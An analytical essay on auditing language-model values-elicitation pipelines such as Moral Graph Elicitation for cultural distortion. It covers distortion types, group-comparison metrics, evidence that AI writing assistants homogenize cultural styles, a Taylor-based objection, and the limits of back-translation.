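# Auditing language-model values elicitation for cultural distortion

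## How a language model turns a person's words into a recorded value

Values elicitation is the practice of asking members of the public what they care about and turning their answers into guidance for how an AI system should behave. Since 2023, several projects have used a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text to converse and write, for much of this work. The model interviews each person, rewrites the answers in a standard form, groups similar ones and helps to rank them. These steps make up an elicitation pipeline. The original statement is what the participant said or wrote, in their own language and words. The rewritten value is the model's standardized version of that statement, which the AI developer receives.

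People's values are worth eliciting because a small team inside a company usually decides how a chatbot answers questions on which the public disagrees. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) starts from the premise that no single person or institution should decide ideal AI behavior for everyone. The company compared the views of about 1,000 people with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and changed some passages as a result. A Google DeepMind study, *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), adds the more specific reason that values vary across cultures, but the people who rate AI outputs for safety datasets come from a narrow range of places.

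Surveys and comment boards can handle large numbers of people, but they tend to collect slogans. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) gives the examples "Abolish the Police" and "Family Values". Either phrase might signal political membership or be shorthand for a worked-out position on community safety or child welfare, and the text alone doesn't show which. A good interviewer would ask, but hiring good interviewers for thousands of people is expensive. A language model can ask all of them follow-up questions at once, which is how Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* covered interviews in 70 languages.

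### Moral Graph Elicitation: from scenario to card

Moral Graph Elicitation is one of the most fully documented of these pipelines. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes the method and a trial of it. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group, did the work with funding from the program reviewed in OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). That program gave grants to ten teams, out of nearly 1,000 applicants, to design ways for the public to help govern AI.

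The trial recruited 500 people who matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the language model throughout. The median participant finished in 15 minutes, and 97% reached a recorded value. The final result contained 85 distinct values and 100 links between them.

Each participant first chose one of three scenarios, written as questions a user might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a user asks what weapons the January 6th rioters used. In the third, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old son behave when he refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer. The participant typed what ChatGPT should consider in its reply, and a chatbot then asked follow-up questions.

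The chatbot was meant to elicit values, which Klingefjord and his coauthors, following the philosopher Charles Taylor, define as criteria that a person uses in making choices and that are not merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may look for one that is open and that allows an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion reflects what the person cherishes. An "attentional policy" is the paper's term for whatever a person attends to when choosing, and a value is a set of non-instrumental attentional policies that tend to go together in one kind of situation.

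Few people talk this way unprompted, so the chatbot could ask four kinds of question. It could ask what the participant pays attention to in similar choices, or what good thing a rule exists to protect. If those questions failed, it could ask for a story from the participant's life, or ask whom the participant admires and what that person would notice. Before moving on, it had to check that the policies mattered to the participant for their own sake.

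A second prompt then turned the policies into a values card, which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to when choosing. One card from the parenting scenario is titled "Igniting Curiosity", and its list includes moments when the other person's eyes light up with interest and opportunities to guide them toward their passions. In a short talk on the method, *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, the presenter tells the audience to ignore the title and description, which the model generates, and look at the list. The list is supposed to separate people who use the same word for different things. Klingefjord and colleagues show three cards that stem from "honesty". One is about matching claims to evidence, another is about avoiding misinterpretation, and the third is about whether the words feel true in the speaker's body.

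The participant could ask for changes to the card until satisfied. In the one complete interview that Klingefjord and colleagues publish, a woman answered the abortion scenario by saying that life is sacred to God and that the girl would be committing murder. The chatbot asked for personal experience, and she described a time in college when she had thought she was pregnant. Several questions later, it produced a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She accepted it on condition that it applied only to Christians, since encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card was personal to her and would not guide conversations with all users, which seems inconsistent with the project's aim of a single model for everybody. She refused again, the chatbot asked her to consider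 only her own dealings with ChatGPT, and she said yes, "but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value, but the transcript contains no revised card.

### From card to moral graph

Five hundred interviews produce hundreds of cards, many of them near-duplicates. The pipeline merges these, treating several rewritten values as one, by comparing each new card with a pool of existing cards that starts out empty. The software converts the card's list, without its title, into an embedding, a string of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and finds the nearest cards in the pool. It then prompts the model to judge whether any of them is the same value. As written, the test is strict. Someone following one card must attend to exactly the same things as someone following the other, the two cards must be about equally detailed, and both participants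 must regard any remaining difference as an oversight.

If the model finds a match, the participant sees the older card and rates how well it represents what they care about. Otherwise, the new card joins the pool. According to the appendix describing this procedure, the software does not immediately show the participant the new card. This seems inconsistent with the published interview, in which the woman reads her card in the chat. If the appendix is right, a participant whose card matches an older one may only ever see a card that the model wrote from someone else's interview. Most new cards must have had a match, since about 485 people reached a card and only 85 cards remained. Assuming one card per person, about 400 participants, more than four in five, ended up with a card that came from someone else's interview.

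The next stage links the surviving values cards into a moral graph, using participants' judgments that one value is wiser than another in a given context. Here, value A is wiser than value B for a person if, once they have learned to choose by A, they no longer need B, because A captures what was important about B or balances it against other things that matter. The contexts are short labels, such as "When advising someone in distress", that the model writes from the scenarios. Participants first see these labels when they vote.

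The pipeline uses transition stories because asking people directly which of two values is wiser would mostly collect preferences. In each story, the model depicts a fictional person who used to live by one value and now lives by another. The model first states what both values were really about, then what the person came to understand about the first value, and then how each item on the old card's list changes. Finally, it writes the story in the first person.

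In one published story about motivation, the narrator moves from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity". The narrator used to believe in routines and role models but felt exhausted and uninspired. After chatting with a friend about astronomy, the narrator happily spends hours on research and concludes that growth through curiosity is more enjoyable and lasting than growth through discipline. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's bias can affect such stories.

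Each participant read three of these stories, chosen for closeness to the participant's own card, and answered yes, no or not sure to whether the person in the story had become wiser. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, a first report on the trial from October 2023, explains that links were kept if most voters agreed, few thought the arrow should point the other way, and the answers did not scatter widely across the options. That report counts 71 candidate links with enough votes to judge, two of which were rejected because people disagreed about the direction. The later paper has 100 links. Either way, each link had few votes. Three stories for each of 500 people makes at most 1,500 votes, or an average of at most 15 for each of the 100 links.

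Ranking comes last, and for this the pipeline borrows PageRank, the algorithm that Google's founders devised to order web pages. Each card's score depends on the scores of the cards that point to it:

$$PR(v) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d \sum_{u \to v} \frac{PR(u)}{L(u)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of cards, $L(u)$ is the number of links leading out of card $u$, and $d$ is a constant, usually 0.85. Suppose one participant judges A wiser than B, and another judges D wiser than A. A plain count gives A and D one vote each. Under PageRank, the scores of B, A and D are in the ratio 1 to 1.85 to 2.57, because D's score includes part of the support that A received. In the trial, PageRank helped a card called "Informed Autonomy", the most common one among women who said they had had or considered an abortion. As more votes came in, the card rose toward the top of the PageRank order, while its position by direct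 votes slipped slightly.

The woman with the "Religious Adherence" card began by saying, "Do what Jesus would want you to do." Her card went into a branch of the graph about religion. The winner of that branch was "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT should consider a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of personal conscience.

In the paper's notation, the process is a function $MGE: (S,U) \to (C,V,E)$ that takes scenarios and users as inputs and returns contexts, values and edges (the links). The outputs don't include the users' original statements. Klingefjord and colleagues say that anyone auditing the graph can trace a winning value back to what individual users typed, which is true as long as someone keeps the chat logs and can read them.

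### Runs in other countries and languages

The logs were easy to read because everyone in the trial wrote in English. Klingefjord and colleagues recruited only Americans because of cost, and they leave open how well the process would work in Nigeria, China or the United Arab Emirates. The Meaning Alignment Institute planned a worldwide run with 100 scenarios and estimated that participants and computation would cost $50,000. That run does not seem to have happened, as the institute announced no run abroad in its posts up to February 2026. Its project list includes a large synthetic moral graph, which is under way, and a proposal about housing policy in San Francisco. *Full-Stack Alignment*, from December 2025, still cites only the 2024 study.

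Two other projects have collected responses from people in many countries, but neither builds values cards or a moral graph. In OpenAI's 2025 exercise, participants from 19 countries, including Mexico, ranked four possible replies to each prompt and explained their choices. Either a researcher or a model then turned patterns in their answers into proposed rules. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues Challenge* draws on responses from thousands of people in more than 70 countries.

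Participants in OpenAI's exercise had to be able to read English but could write their reasons in their native language, so translation ran only from the participant to the company. OpenAI did not take the final proposals back to the participants, and it concedes that its interpretation may not match what they meant. Spoken answers must also be transcribed before they can be translated. OpenAI reports that a team in its grant program from Rappler, a news organization in the Philippines, struggled to transcribe Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon because speech recognition tools handle those languages poorly.

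Building a moral graph from a multilingual population would require translating in both directions more than once. The table lists the texts at each step of the American procedure and shows where translation would be needed if the participant spoke Spanish and the cards were in English.

| Step | Text in | Text out | Who sees both | Where translation would enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Scenario, participant's answers | Chat transcript | Participant and model | Questions into Spanish, answers into English |
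| Extraction and card | Transcript | Attentional policies, then title, summary and list | Model; participant if the chat displays the card | Card into Spanish for approval |
| Merging | New card, nearby older cards | One surviving card | Model; participant sees the survivor | Survivor into Spanish |
| Context label | Scenario | Short phrase | Participants, when they vote | Label into Spanish |
| Transition story | Two cards and a label | First-person story | Voters, who may not have written either card | Cards and story into Spanish |
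| Vote | Story and cards | Yes, no or not sure | The voter | None |
| Ranking | Links that survive the vote | Ordered cards | Anyone who opens the published graph | Cards into each reader's language |

With a multilingual model, some of these translations would not be recorded. The model can chat in Spanish and write the card directly in English, so there is no English version of the participant's answer to inspect.

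### An invented example: *respeto*

In an invented example, a grandmother in Mexico picks the parenting scenario and answers in Spanish that the boy must learn *respeto*, by which she means the deference a child owes his elders. The English translation uses "respect", the standard dictionary equivalent. The model works from the English and writes a card titled "Mutual respect", which includes the child's own voice among the things to attend to. The merging step then compares her card with the pool and files it under an older card called "Healthy communication".

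She said that the boy should listen to his elders, but the graph now groups her with people who want his elders to listen to him. The card format could have prevented this, because it is meant to separate values that share a word, as it did with the three kinds of honesty. A list that mentioned how the boy answers his grandmother would have been clearly different from one about the child's own voice. But by the time the software wrote the list, it had only the word "respect" to work from. Under the American procedure, it would now show her the "Healthy communication" card in Spanish and ask how well the card represents what she cares about. She may well say that it does, since she is unlikely to object to healthy communication.

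## What counts as cultural distortion

The model turned the grandmother's *respeto* into "healthy communication" without making an obvious mistake, but it filled each gap in her meaning with an assumption about families that she doesn't share.

Cultural distortion occurs when the pipeline systematically changes a participant's meaning in line with the assumptions of a culture other than their own. This definition excludes several other ways a card can differ from what someone said.

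Random error is one of them. Language models write slightly different text on each run. If the software processed the grandmother's interview 100 times and some cards were wrongly about homework, others about patience or screen time, in no particular pattern, the pipeline would be unreliable, but it wouldn't favor any culture. Over many participants, such errors roughly cancel out. If 80 of the 100 cards mentioned the child's own voice, which she never brought up, the errors wouldn't cancel, and recruiting more participants like her would only make the wrong result look more certain.

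Plain mistranslation differs from cultural distortion. The Spanish *embarazada* means "pregnant", and cultural assumptions don't explain why a translator would write "embarrassed". But the boundary isn't sharp. Some languages have separate words for a father's brother and a mother's brother, with different obligations attached to each. If the model always translates both as "uncle", the mistranslation is systematic and follows English ideas about kinship.

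A participant may also want the change. For example, she might say "family comes first" and, when the chatbot asks, explain that she would never leave her parents to live alone. Her explanation changes the text a great deal, but the new content came from her, and an auditor can find it in the transcript.

Finally, a participant may have changed her mind for reasons unrelated to the pipeline. The woman with the "Religious Adherence" card told the chatbot that she used to be pro-choice and had changed her view as she matured in her faith. A participant could also change her mind during the interview, since 15 minutes of questions about what matters would make most people think. The change is her own if she now rejects her first answer and can say what convinced her, but it came from the pipeline if she stands by that answer and the card contradicts it.

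### Seven types of distortion

A check that finds one type of distortion can easily miss another, so it helps to name each type. The examples in the table are invented.

| Type | Original statement | Rewritten value |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution of a concept | "A child owes his elders *respeto*." | Parent and child respect each other |
| Omission | "I fast because God commands it." | Keeping up meaningful rituals |
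| Addition | "I ask my grandfather before I sell land." | Asking my grandfather, then checking that the decision feels right to me |
| Loss of specificity | "The eldest son pays for his sisters' weddings." | Supporting one's family |
| Change of strength or stance | "You must never turn away a guest." | Trying to be welcoming |
| Change of frame | Duty to choice: "I owe my parents care." Family to individual: "What would this marriage do to our family?" | "I choose to care for my parents because it fulfills me." "Is this marriage right for me?" |
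| Exclusion by format | "That is for the elders to decide, not me." | No card, because a card needs the participant's own criteria for choosing |

Several types of distortion can occur in one card. Exclusion by format is the hardest to spot because it may leave no text to inspect. An auditor could look for it among the 3% of participants in the American trial who never reached a recorded value. More often, the chatbot would probably keep asking until the participant said something that fits on a card, so the exclusion would look like a substitution.

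### Comparing groups

Every rewrite changes something. A card is much shorter than an interview and leaves things out even when the participant and the model share all their assumptions. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the pipeline changes one group's statements more than another's, or moves them in a different direction. This is differential distortion. For a group $g$ with $n_g$ participants, the mean distance between original statements and rewritten values is

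$$D_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} d(o_i, r_i)$$

Here $o_i$ is participant $i$'s original statement, $r_i$ is the rewritten value, and $d$ is a measure of distance in meaning, for example from 0 for the same meaning to 1 for unrelated meanings. The auditor looks at $D_g - D_h$, the difference in distance between two groups. If the distance is 0.35 for Mexican participants and 0.20 for Americans, then 0.20 may be the change that standardizing ordinarily causes, and the auditor needs to explain the other 0.15.

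Distance has no direction, however. Suppose the pipeline moves both groups by 0.30, but scatters the American statements every which way and pushes all the Mexican ones from duty toward choice. $D_g - D_h$ is zero, yet only the Mexicans have lost something in common. To catch this, the auditor can score each text on a scale $s$ from 0 (pure duty) to 1 (pure choice) and average the change:

$$S_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \left[ s(r_i) - s(o_i) \right]$$

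A positive $S_g$ means the pipeline moved the group toward choice. The auditor needs a separate scale for each kind of shift they suspect, so this measure can't detect shifts that nobody thought to look for.

A pipeline can produce a gap between groups while applying the same procedure to everybody. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model writers who share one language model. In one version, each writer settles on a blend of their preferred style and the model's. Carried over to values elicitation, with $q$ for the model's default answer and $\lambda$ for the strength of its pull, the blend is

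$$r_i = (1-\lambda)\,o_i + \lambda q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r_i - o_i = \lambda\,(q - o_i)$$

If $\lambda$ is the same for everyone, a person who starts twice as far from the default moves twice as far toward it. Meanings don't really blend this simply, and the original model is about style and rests on theory and simulation. Still, it suggests that treating everyone the same way can distort some people's meanings more than others'.

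Thejaswi and colleagues measure how much the writers differ from one another, which is different from what $D_g$ measures. If a pipeline replaced everyone's values with equally varied ones, that diversity would stay the same but $D_g$ would rise sharply. They also point out that some convergence is useful because shared conventions make text easier to understand. Merging two cards that mean the same thing is also useful.

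### Evidence from AI writing assistants

The closest measurements come from experiments in which people write with AI help. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) reports an early one with 118 participants, 60 from India and 58 from the United States, each of whom had always lived in one country. Each participant wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favorite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The experiment randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to see suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept by pressing a key. The other 24 Indians and 29 Americans wrote without suggestions.

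The researchers converted the texts into embeddings and compared Indian with American texts on the same topic. The average similarity was 0.48 without AI suggestions and 0.54 with them, where 1 is the maximum. To find out whether one group's writing had changed or both, the researchers compared each group's AI-assisted texts with the other group's unaided ones. The suggestions brought the Indians closer to natural American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and the Americans closer to natural Indian writing by 0.12.

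They also trained a classifier to guess a writer's country. Its accuracy was 90.6% on unaided texts and 83.5% on assisted ones. For the leave emails alone, which gave writers little reason to mention local foods or festivals, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "India" would have scored 55%. Grammar correction doesn't seem to explain the convergence, since the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

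Essays written with AI suggestions omitted cultural details or described them less specifically. An Indian participant writing about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, while one with suggestions wrote about sweets, gifts and a time of "happiness and warmth". An essay on biryani written without AI specified the Malabar style, with nutmeg and a date chutney, while one written with AI praised its "rich flavors and spices". The model's first suggestion for a favorite food was always pizza or sushi. No Indian participant chose sushi without AI, but three did with it.

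These effects are small and less certain than the significance tests imply. The unaided similarity score averages 2,784 pairs of texts, but only 53 people wrote them, and the tests treat the pairs as independent. Indian participants also accepted more suggestions, 25% against 19%, so some of the difference reflects heavier use of the tool. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this heavier use is part of the finding, because trust in AI varies between cultures. A more basic limit for elicitation is that $D_g$ can't be calculated from this experiment, because different people wrote with and without AI and so no assisted text has an original to compare it with.

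Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, got closer by having the same people write with and without AI. The 86 Japanese and 89 American participants each wrote three awkward emails to a boss in their own language. They wrote the first without AI. For the other two, they could start from an AI draft, one direct and the other deferential, with repeated apologies. The researchers counted markers of indirectness and politeness per 100 words and subtracted each person's score on the unaided email. The average changes were as follows.

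| | Direct draft | Deferential draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese participants | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American participants | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Each column shows a differential shift, which an auditor would look for. The direct draft moved the Japanese 3.17 points further than the Americans, and the deferential draft moved the Americans 4.67 points further than the Japanese. A Western default is therefore only one possible cause of such a shift. As the blending formula predicts, any default moves people further the further they start from it.

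The pull was also very strong. Participants could edit the drafts freely, but on average more than 85% of the words in their final emails came from the draft. In the main statistical model, each extra point in someone's unaided score went with a change 0.93 points lower, so the final score rose by only about 0.07. This means a person's own style barely showed in the final email, and $\lambda$ was somewhere near 0.9. That figure is probably too high, because the scenario changed from one email to the next, which would weaken the link between a person's scores even without AI. Sakai and colleagues also chose the drafts with the greatest contrast in style, so ordinary drafts would presumably produce smaller shifts.

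Both experiments concern help with writing, but in an elicitation pipeline the model writes the whole card. That makes the pipeline more like the rewriting that *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) examines.

The apparent size of the distortion also depends on the choice of $d$. In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) gave five small open models 1,490 texts, most of them in Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English, and asked them to improve the grammar, clarity or professional polish. "Kindly do the needful", an Indian English phrase, might become "Please complete the task". When asked for a more professional text, the models erased 71.5% of politeness markers and 37.1% of distinctive vocabulary. Yet the average similarity between the embeddings of originals and rewrites, across all prompts, was about 0.75.

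An auditor who used embedding distance for $d$ would have ranked the five models in exactly the reverse order of how many markers they erased. Mistral-7B stayed closest to the originals, with an embedding similarity of 0.857, but erased the most markers. Qwen3-8B had the lowest similarity, 0.589, and erased the fewest. The other three models fell between them and followed the same pattern.

Counting cultural markers can also miss lost meaning. A prompt asking the models to preserve cultural voice cut erasure by 29%, but some rewrites kept the word "kindly" and lost the respect for rank that it expresses. Navneet and colleagues made these judgments using word matching and a language model, and they plan to involve speakers of the language varieties later.

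A difference between groups may also have nothing to do with culture. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes life, and had language models summarize them. Every model's summaries were less representative of participants who considered their own opinion a minority one. If Mexicans made up 5% of an elicitation sample, merging might lose their values because they were rare. An auditor could check this by looking at whether merging also lost equally rare values held by Americans.

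### A hard case: the religious leader

The definition is harder to apply when the pipeline tries to identify the values behind what a participant said. Klingefjord and colleagues include a table comparing different kinds of guidance for the scenario of the Christian girl who is considering an abortion. One row pairs the rule "Follow the word of the religious leader" with two criteria in the style of a values card, one about helping her find people "with more wisdom and life experience" and the other about seeing her life through the eyes of someone older. Real participants supplied the criteria, but nothing indicates that any of them started from the rule. The row therefore shows what the method's designers think lies behind such a rule, not how one participant's answer changed.

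They would call the step from rule to criterion a clarification, because a rule, like a slogan, can hide different reasons. In their example, someone who believes in flat organizations might want to hear out the disempowered, or might think that large hierarchies are inefficient. Others hold a position because of peer pressure. A pipeline that recorded only the position would group all these people together.

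The criterion is also easier to use. The same row lists "Authority, Tradition" as the value in the ordinary, broad sense, and it's hard to see how anyone could grade a chatbot's reply against those two words. But a grader can check whether a reply helps the girl find an experienced person to talk to. The designers also think many conflicts over values are illusory because they are really conflicts between slogans. For example, a secular voter who would never accept the religious leader might accept the wise elder.

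The case for calling it distortion is that the rule was to follow a religious leader, and the criteria mention neither following nor the leader. They replace the leader's office with experience, but a priest's authority comes from his office, so a 30-year-old priest has it and a wise 80-year-old atheist doesn't. Getting some perspective is also weaker than following, and it means the girl makes the decision herself after hearing advice. All of these changes lean toward individual choice.

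For comparison, the slogan in the row above is "Pro-choice", and one of the matching criteria is about encouraging the person to make their own choice without imposing an agenda. The slogan's central idea has survived. Two rows are too few to establish a pattern, but differential distortion would look like this. Both sides are American and write in English, so "culture" in the definition can't just mean nationality.

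The designers are surely right about some people. A woman might trust her pastor because he has sat with many dying people and seen a lot, and a retired midwife might serve her just as well. Another woman trusts her pastor because she believes he speaks for God, so the midwife's experience is irrelevant to her. Asking what the girl should do if her young pastor and her experienced grandmother disagree would distinguish the two women. The designers' criterion clarifies what a participant meant if she would side with the grandmother, and distorts it if she would side with the pastor.

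Klingefjord and colleagues' definition of a wiser value points to the same test, since it requires that the person no longer need the old value. A "shift in focus" to a different good doesn't count. The woman whose pastor speaks for God, for example, still needs her pastor, so replacing that value wouldn't meet the requirement. But the pipeline applies this standard only to links between finished cards, not to the step from a participant's first words to her card.

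So little of the rule is left that, without an answer to the question about the grandmother, the burden of proof seems to lie with whoever calls this clarification. The method can produce a card with religious content, as "Religious Adherence" showed. But its designers also count a move away from ideology as a success, and the prompt they use to rate answers as ideological lists "strong normative judgments about the lives of others" as a sign. Such judgments are an ordinary part of a morality built on duties, so the designers' measure could count the loss of these judgments as an improvement.

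### Taylor's objection

Charles Taylor, whose definition of values the method adopts, also supplies the material for an argument that there is nothing here to distort. It comes from "What is Human Agency?", the essay that Klingefjord and his coauthors cite for the definition. According to *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, a study of Taylor's central concept, the essay is a revision of a 1976 paper called "Responsibility for Self". Carrigan (2022), in *Groping nervously towards the expression of inner life*, quotes the key passage. Laid out as an objection to auditing, the argument runs like this:

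1. Much of what motivates people does not come to them ready-made. Before they put it into words, it is inchoate or confused.
2. People can't avoid putting it into words or images, because they are creatures of language.
3. Putting a motive into words is unlike describing an object. A table stays the same when someone calls it brown, but when a woman concludes that what she wants is to be a good daughter, this partly shapes what she wants.
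4. A rewrite can distort something only if the content of the original was already fixed.
5. Therefore a rewritten value can't distort the participant's value. It is one more step in forming it.

Taylor provides the first three premises. His 1971 essay *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* supports the third by calling humans self-interpreting animals, whose interpretations of their experience help make up its meaning. An opponent of auditing has to add the fourth. On this view, the grandmother may never have had to say what *respeto* requires, and she arrived at healthy communication by talking it over with a chatbot.

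The first three premises are plausible, and the third will be familiar to anyone who has found out what they think by arguing about it. The fourth is weak, and the best reason to reject it also comes from Taylor. In the 1971 essay, Taylor argues that interpretation needs at least a relative distinction between a meaning and its expression. Otherwise, nobody could say that one text expresses clearly what another expressed confusedly. But if a meaning can be expressed more clearly, it can also be expressed less well. Even an unfinished original can rule some things out. A half-drawn horse leaves the horse's color open, but it would be wrong to complete the drawing as a boat.

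Carrigan reads Taylor in much this way, as describing a lifelong struggle in which what people say fails to do justice to what they are trying to say. Their words can fail in this way only if there is something for them to fall short of. The objection that there is no original to distort would also be awkward for defenders of the pipeline. There would be no original to clarify either, so the claim that a wiser value clarifies what was important about an older one would be empty.

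An audit also does not need access to a fully formed value in the participant's head, because $D_g$ compares two existing texts. "Children should listen to their elders" and "elders should listen to their children" differ in meaning, whether or not the grandmother's motives were fully formed when she sat down.

If the third premise is true, the model's wording matters more. Taylor describes people forming their own motives by finding words for them, but here the model offers the words. A participant who reads a fluent card about healthy communication may come to care about it partly because she read the card. If the cards lean toward one culture for thousands of participants, the pipeline is changing values as well as misreporting them. Comparing groups would reveal the lean even if no single card could be shown to be wrong.

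This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Some participants will have no settled view when they start, and two incompatible cards could both fairly complete what they said. An auditor should mark those cases as undetermined and leave them out of the count of distortions. Asking the participant afterward which card is right won't fully resolve these cases, since reading a card can itself change her answer.

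## Back-translation

An auditor comparing a participant's words with her card may not be able to read the words. The usual workaround is back-translation, in which a second translator turns the translated text back into its first language and the auditor compares the result with the original. Researchers have checked questionnaires this way for half a century. According to *The TRAPD approach as a method for questionnaire translation*, it is the most popular way to ensure that a translated questionnaire is sound, and a panel of experts still recommends it in *A checklist for translating and adapting questionnaires (CTAQ) in healthcare research* (2025).

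### Brislin's method

The standard reference is *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (Brislin, 1970). Richard Brislin, a psychologist, worked at the University of Guam with 94 bilingual students, most of whom spoke English and a language of the Pacific islands such as Chamorro or Palauan. In outline, his method works like this:

1. The researcher writes a text that is easy to translate, with simple sentences, few pronouns and no metaphors.
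2. A bilingual person translates it.
3. A second bilingual person, who has not seen the original, translates it back.
4. Someone compares the two versions in the first language and writes down every difference that would change the meaning.
5. The researcher goes over the differences with the translators, who correct the translation and repeat the process. The researcher can also reword the original if part of it won't translate.

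The fourth step explains the method's appeal, since the person doing it needs only one language.

Brislin also tested how well the comparison works. *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires* (Coulthard, 2013) reviews the results in detail. Coulthard is a translator who opposes the method, but the figures are Brislin's own. Two raters each compared 90 back-translated essays with the originals. Their error counts correlated at 0.71 to 0.93, but they often listed different errors. Depending on the type of essay, only 51% to 64% of the errors on the longer list were also on the other rater's list.

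Other raters, who knew both languages, compared the originals directly with the translations. Their counts correlated with the back-translation counts at 0.58, so either set explains only about a third of the variation in the other (0.58² ≈ 0.34). The back-translation counts had almost no correlation (−0.02) with how well readers of the translations answered questions about them. Brislin thought the questions may have been too easy to separate good translations from bad ones, which is plausible because most readers made few mistakes. Still, these results suggest that back-translation gives a rough idea of a translation's overall quality but is poor at identifying which sentences are wrong.

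### Where it fits in an elicitation pipeline

A pipeline that works in English and interviews people in Spanish has three kinds of text that a translator could send back.

| Text | Translation | Back-translation | The auditor must read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview question | English to Spanish | Into English | English |
| Participant's answer | Spanish to English | Into Spanish | Spanish |
| Card shown for approval | English to Spanish | Into English | English |

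An auditor who reads only English can therefore check the questions and the cards, which are the project's own words, but not the participant's answer, which matters most and is in Spanish. The participant could check the translation of her answer herself if the software translated the English version back into Spanish and asked her whether that is what she said.

Questions are worth back-translating too. *Translating Answers to Open-ended Survey Questions in Cross-cultural Research* (Behr, 2015) describes a survey item about whether immigrants should "adapt" more to a country's way of life. The Spanish version and its follow-up question both used *integrarse* ("integrate"). Spanish respondents then talked about integration quite often, and Behr could not rule out that they were echoing the question. A literal back-translation would probably have returned "integrate" and exposed the change.

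Back-translation can't test the step from interview to card. Translating a short card into Spanish can't recover a long conversation, so differences between the two don't prove distortion. If the model wrote an English card directly from a Spanish chat, the auditor could ask it to translate the chat into English and then back-translate that version, but the translation may not reflect how the model interpreted the chat when it wrote the card.

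### Two premises

The case for back-translation rests on two premises:

1. A faithful translation returns the original meaning. A changed return therefore shows that the translation contains an error.
2. An unfaithful translation returns a different meaning. An unchanged return therefore shows that the translation is sound.

Neither premise implies the other. If only the first were true, an auditor could trust every flag but learn nothing from a clean result. If only the second were true, a clean result would be reassuring, but many flags would be false alarms.

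The first premise fails whenever the back-translator makes a mistake, because the auditor can't tell from the two English texts which translator made it. It also fails when the two texts use different but equally good words. *The Institute for Medical Technology Assessment Productivity Cost Questionnaire (iPCQ)* reports that most of the discrepancies found in translating an Arabic health questionnaire were different words with the same meaning. The back-translation did catch an extra word when "work" came back as "work task".

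The second premise is weaker, and Brislin gave three reasons for doubting it. Translators may share a rule for swapping two words that don't mean quite the same thing, such as "amigo" and "friend". The back-translator may make sense of a bad translation and so repair it. Or the first translator may keep English grammar, which makes the text easy to turn back into English but useless for questioning someone who speaks no English.

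A translation can also use a defensible word that readers connect with a different concept. *Lessons learned from the translation of the Internalised Stigma of Mental Illness* reports on an English questionnaire translated into isiXhosa, a South African language. One item reads "I can't contribute anything to society because I have a mental illness". All the participants understood "society" as "community" and thought the item was about giving money or labor to their own community. If a back-translator had written "society" again, comparing the English texts would not have revealed the problem.

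Some differences disappear in back-translation because English doesn't mark them. Spanish has a familiar *tú* and a formal *usted*, and both come back as "you". A back-translation check would therefore miss a chatbot that called the grandmother *tú* while asking her about respect.

Instructions to the back-translator don't solve the problem. *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations* (Behr and Hanke, 2019) says back-translators should document what the translation says without improving it. The 2025 checklist prefers a flexible, readable version to a word-for-word one. *Don't Fix Bad Translations* (Bundgaard and Brøgger, 2018) notes that medical guidelines don't seem to agree on the right approach. A translator who aims for readable English is more likely to repair errors, while one who works word by word is more likely to return the original word even when the translation conveys a different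 concept.

### Tests on real questionnaires

Behr (2017), in *Assessing the use of back translation*, used the records of the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey, whose organizers had already back-translated the questionnaire. Behr had additional people repeat the comparison between the originals and the back-translations, and they were inconsistent in which flaws they detected, as Brislin's raters had been more than 40 years earlier. Behr then had native speakers check the translations directly. This check showed that back-translation had found some real problems, but had also raised quite a few false alarms and, more importantly in Behr's view, missed many other problems.

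Behr and Hanke give an example of each outcome:

- **True detection:** An item mentioned charities, with fundraising and campaigning as examples. The German translator used *Wahlkampf*, which came back as "election campaigning".
- **Miss:** "I have felt downhearted and depressed" came back as "I've felt low and depressed". The German word was *depressiv*, which suggests the illness more than a passing mood.
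- **False alarm:** "A club, society or an association not related to your work" came back as "an association, a collective or a federation (without any connection to the professional activity)". The English is odd, but the translation was fine.

The miss is the most useful of these for auditing values. The English word "depressed" can describe a mood or an illness, so anyone who reads only the English can't detect a shift from one to the other.

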